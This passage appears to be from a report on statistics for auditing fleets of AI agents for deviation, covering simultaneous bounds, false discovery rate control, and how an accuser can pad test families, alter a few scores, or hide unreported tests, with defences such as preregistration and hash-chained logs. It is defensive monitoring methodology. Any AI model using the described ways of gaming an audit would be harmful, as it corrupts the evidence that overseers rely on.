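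*Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research* (Goeman and Solari, 2011) gives a method that lets the accuser name any agents and then calculates an upper bound on how many of them are honest. The method tests every possible group of agents, with the null hypothesis that the whole group is honest. It rejects a group only if the tests reject that group and every larger group that contains it. The bound for a list is the size of the largest group within it that the method has not rejected. All the bounds hold together with 95% confidence because they depend on a single test, the one for the group of all the honest agents. At the 5% level, that test wrongly rejects the group at most 5% of the time. If it makes no error, the method cannot reject any group of honest agents, so the bound for any list is at least the number of honest agents in it.

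Suppose three independent agents have p-values of 0.001, 0.06 and 0.06, and the auditor tests groups with Fisher's combination test. The tests reject the hypothesis of no deviation for the first agent alone, for all three pairs and for the trio. The auditor can't accuse either of the other two individually, but their combined p-value is 0.024, so an accuser who names both can say with 95% confidence that at least one deviates.

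Testing every group separately would be impossible in a fleet of 10,000, but there are shortcuts. *Simultaneous Control of All False Discovery Proportions in Large-Scale Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2016) develops the approach for large numbers of tests. If the p-values are independent or positively dependent, the Simes test gives a simple bound. With 95% confidence, for every whole number u at once, fewer than u honest agents have p-values at or below u × 0.05/10,000. For u = 2, this means that at most one honest agent has a p-value at or below 0.00001.

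In the fleet with 100 deviating agents, about 14 deviating agents would have p-values that low. The accuser could name any seven of them, and at most one of the seven would be honest. If the accuser named only two, the bound would still be one, which is half the list. Readers can see from the bound that a short, hand-picked list deserves less trust.

To verify such a bound, a third party needs every p-value in the family, including those of agents that the accuser never mentions. Goeman and Solari also require a finite set of hypotheses that the user can list beforehand. The bound does not cover a new statistic that the accuser thinks of after seeing the records.

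### Padding the family

An accuser can weaken the standard of evidence by adding agents that are certain to fail. *False discovery rate control with compound p-values* (2025) quotes a warning that Finner and Roters gave in 2001. An experimenter who wants to reject one hypothesis can pair it with another that is almost sure to be rejected and test the first at level 2α. With α = 0.05, the experimenter wrongly rejects the first hypothesis 10% of the time, but only half of the two rejections are then false, so the FDR is still 5%. Similarly, an accuser who has 19 certain deviators can accuse a twentieth agent without any evidence and still keep the false share of the list to at most 5%.

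Padding a fleet with agents that plainly deviate loosens the threshold of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, although the procedure never allows an accusation with a p-value above α. With α = 0.05 and 10,000 honest agents, a lone accusation requires a p-value of at most 0.000005. If the accuser adds 1,000 plainly deviating agents, perhaps built for the purpose, the threshold rises to about 0.0048 and the list of accused agents includes about 48 honest ones. The FDR is about 4.5%, which is within the 5% limit. But if the accuser then leaves out the 1,000 and publishes only the other 48 names, every published accusation is false.

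*Private False Discovery Rate Control* (2015) considers an even more powerful adversary, who knows all the real deviators and can choose their p-values. The adversary may pick any set of agents, as long as each has a p-value within the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold for a set of that size. This restriction is the p-value version of self-consistency, so the FDR at a nominal level of 5% is at most 20% if the p-values are independent or positively dependent.

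A reader can apply this restriction to a published extract. In the padded audit of 11,000 agents, a list of 48 names would require p-values of at most 0.00022, and only about two of the 48 honest agents would meet that threshold. The reader needs to know the size of the full family, and it helps to know why each agent is in it. An accuser who takes the family from a list that someone else maintains, such as a marketplace's register of agents, has less opportunity to pad it.

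### Altering a few scores

Someone who can tamper with scores before the auditor runs the procedure may need to change very few of them to raise the false discovery rate (FDR). In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg*, Chen, Szechtman and Seri (2025) simulated 1,000 independent tests, 100 of which had a real effect, with an FDR limit of 10%. Without tampering, the FDR was 9%. The table shows how far it rose when an attacker altered some of the scores, for different numbers of standard deviations between real effects and null ones.

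| Scores altered | No separation | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 75% | 14% |
| 10 | 99% | 84% | 36% |
| 100 | 99% | 91% | 72% |

One planted accusation hardly matters when real effects are strong and the list of accused agents is long, but it can make up most of the list when effects are weak, because honest reporting then leads to almost no accusations. Chen and colleagues also found that a stricter FDR limit made the procedure more vulnerable when effects were weak, because it shortens the list that honest reporting would produce.

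They also tested the attack on real credit card transactions, in sets of 1,000 that contained 100 frauds. Altering one score had almost no effect. Altering five raised the average false share from 8% to 17%, and altering twenty raised it from 9% to 31%.

The simulated attacker knows which null hypotheses are true. Chen and colleagues expect an attacker without this knowledge to do nearly as well when most null hypotheses are true, as in a mostly honest fleet. The procedure's guarantee holds whatever the deviating agents' scores are, but it assumes that nobody has altered the honest agents' scores. A third party can check this assumption by recomputing the scores from the original records, if someone other than the accuser kept a copy.

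### Registering and logging tests

An accuser can make the family of tests known by depositing a plan with a third party before collecting any data. For a fleet audit, the plan has to name the agents, the records, the statistic, the error limit and the stopping rule. DISCO includes an automatic version of this. The program fixes the statistical test and the null hypothesis before writing the first query about a pattern, and keeps them for all later rounds.

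The third party has to confirm that the plan came before the data. This is easy if the plan concerns actions the agents have not yet taken. It is much harder for a public endpoint, which the accuser may already have queried from another account. An accuser could also register fifty plans and publish the one that worked, so the registry has to show every plan, including those that never led to a report.

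Plans are less useful for exploratory audits, in which one result suggests the next test. In these audits, the accuser can log every test as it happens. To make tampering detectable, the software gives each entry a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from that entry and the previous fingerprint. Changing or deleting an old entry changes every later fingerprint, so a third party who has kept a recent one can detect the change.

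Such a log proves that nobody has altered the entries, but not that it contains every test. To make sure it is complete, the third party could issue the only credentials for querying the agents, or compare the log with the operators' records of incoming requests. Neither check reveals how many ways the accuser analysed transcripts already saved on a private computer. To count those analyses, the third party would have to hold the transcripts and run each analysis on the accuser's behalf.

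With a complete log, the accuser can average the e-values from all the analyses tried on an agent. Suppose the accuser reports 20 analyses, one with an e-value of 600 and 19 with 0.5. The average is about 30, which is enough for a single accusation at the 5% level however much the analyses overlap. But if the accuser tried 200 analyses, and the other 180 also gave 0.5, the average is only about 3.5, which is too low. Without the log, a third party cannot distinguish these two cases.

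A shared record could solve part of the problem of many accusers. Xu, Wang and Ramdas (2021), in *A unified framework for bandit multiple testing*, prove that e-BH controls the FDR even if several testers, who may cooperate or compete, choose their targets based on earlier results. The 40 research groups could therefore add their e-values for each agent to one record, whether or not they had found anything. The third party would need each group to commit to reporting before it saw its own results, or groups would still leave out the disappointing ones.

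### Confirmation on fresh data

An accuser can avoid accounting for the search by testing the suspects again on new records. The new p-value is valid no matter how many agents and statistics the accuser tried beforehand, as long as the accuser chose the suspects and the test before the new records existed. In the example with 1,000 honest agents and ten hits, the accuser could retest each of the ten at level 0.005, and the chance that any of them fails again would be at most 5%.

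The accuser still has to correct for the number of confirmations. Repeating the confirmation on new data until it succeeds brings back the multiple-testing problem of the original search, with a 64% chance of at least one false positive in 20 attempts at the 5% level. A third party must therefore check the dates of the records and the number of attempts. The most convincing arrangement is for the third party to run the confirmation once, from a written accusation.

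Confirming a finding on fresh data protects against chance findings but not against a badly chosen null hypothesis, such as one that would be violated by a harmless change to the system prompt. A failed confirmation can also be misleading, because the operator may have fixed the agent in the meantime.

### When nobody knows how many tests there were

A correction for multiple testing requires either the number of tests or all of their results. If an accuser publishes only one p-value, no formula can correct it, because it could have come from one test or from a million. The table shows how often a search among honest agents would produce at least one p-value of 0.0001 or less, assuming independent tests.

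| Tests actually run | Chance of a p-value of 0.0001 or less |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | More than 99.99% |

A stricter threshold for published accusations doesn't solve the problem, since an accuser who runs enough tests will eventually pass any threshold above zero.

A reader can, however, calculate how many unreported tests an accuser could have run without undermining the reported result. At the 5% level, a p-value of 0.0001 remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for up to 500 tests. An e-value of 2,000 remains significant when averaged over 100 analyses, even if the other 99 gave zero. The reader then has to judge whether the accuser could have run more tests than that. Cost does little to limit the number, because a full test of one served model can cost well under a dollar and reanalysing saved transcripts costs almost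 nothing.
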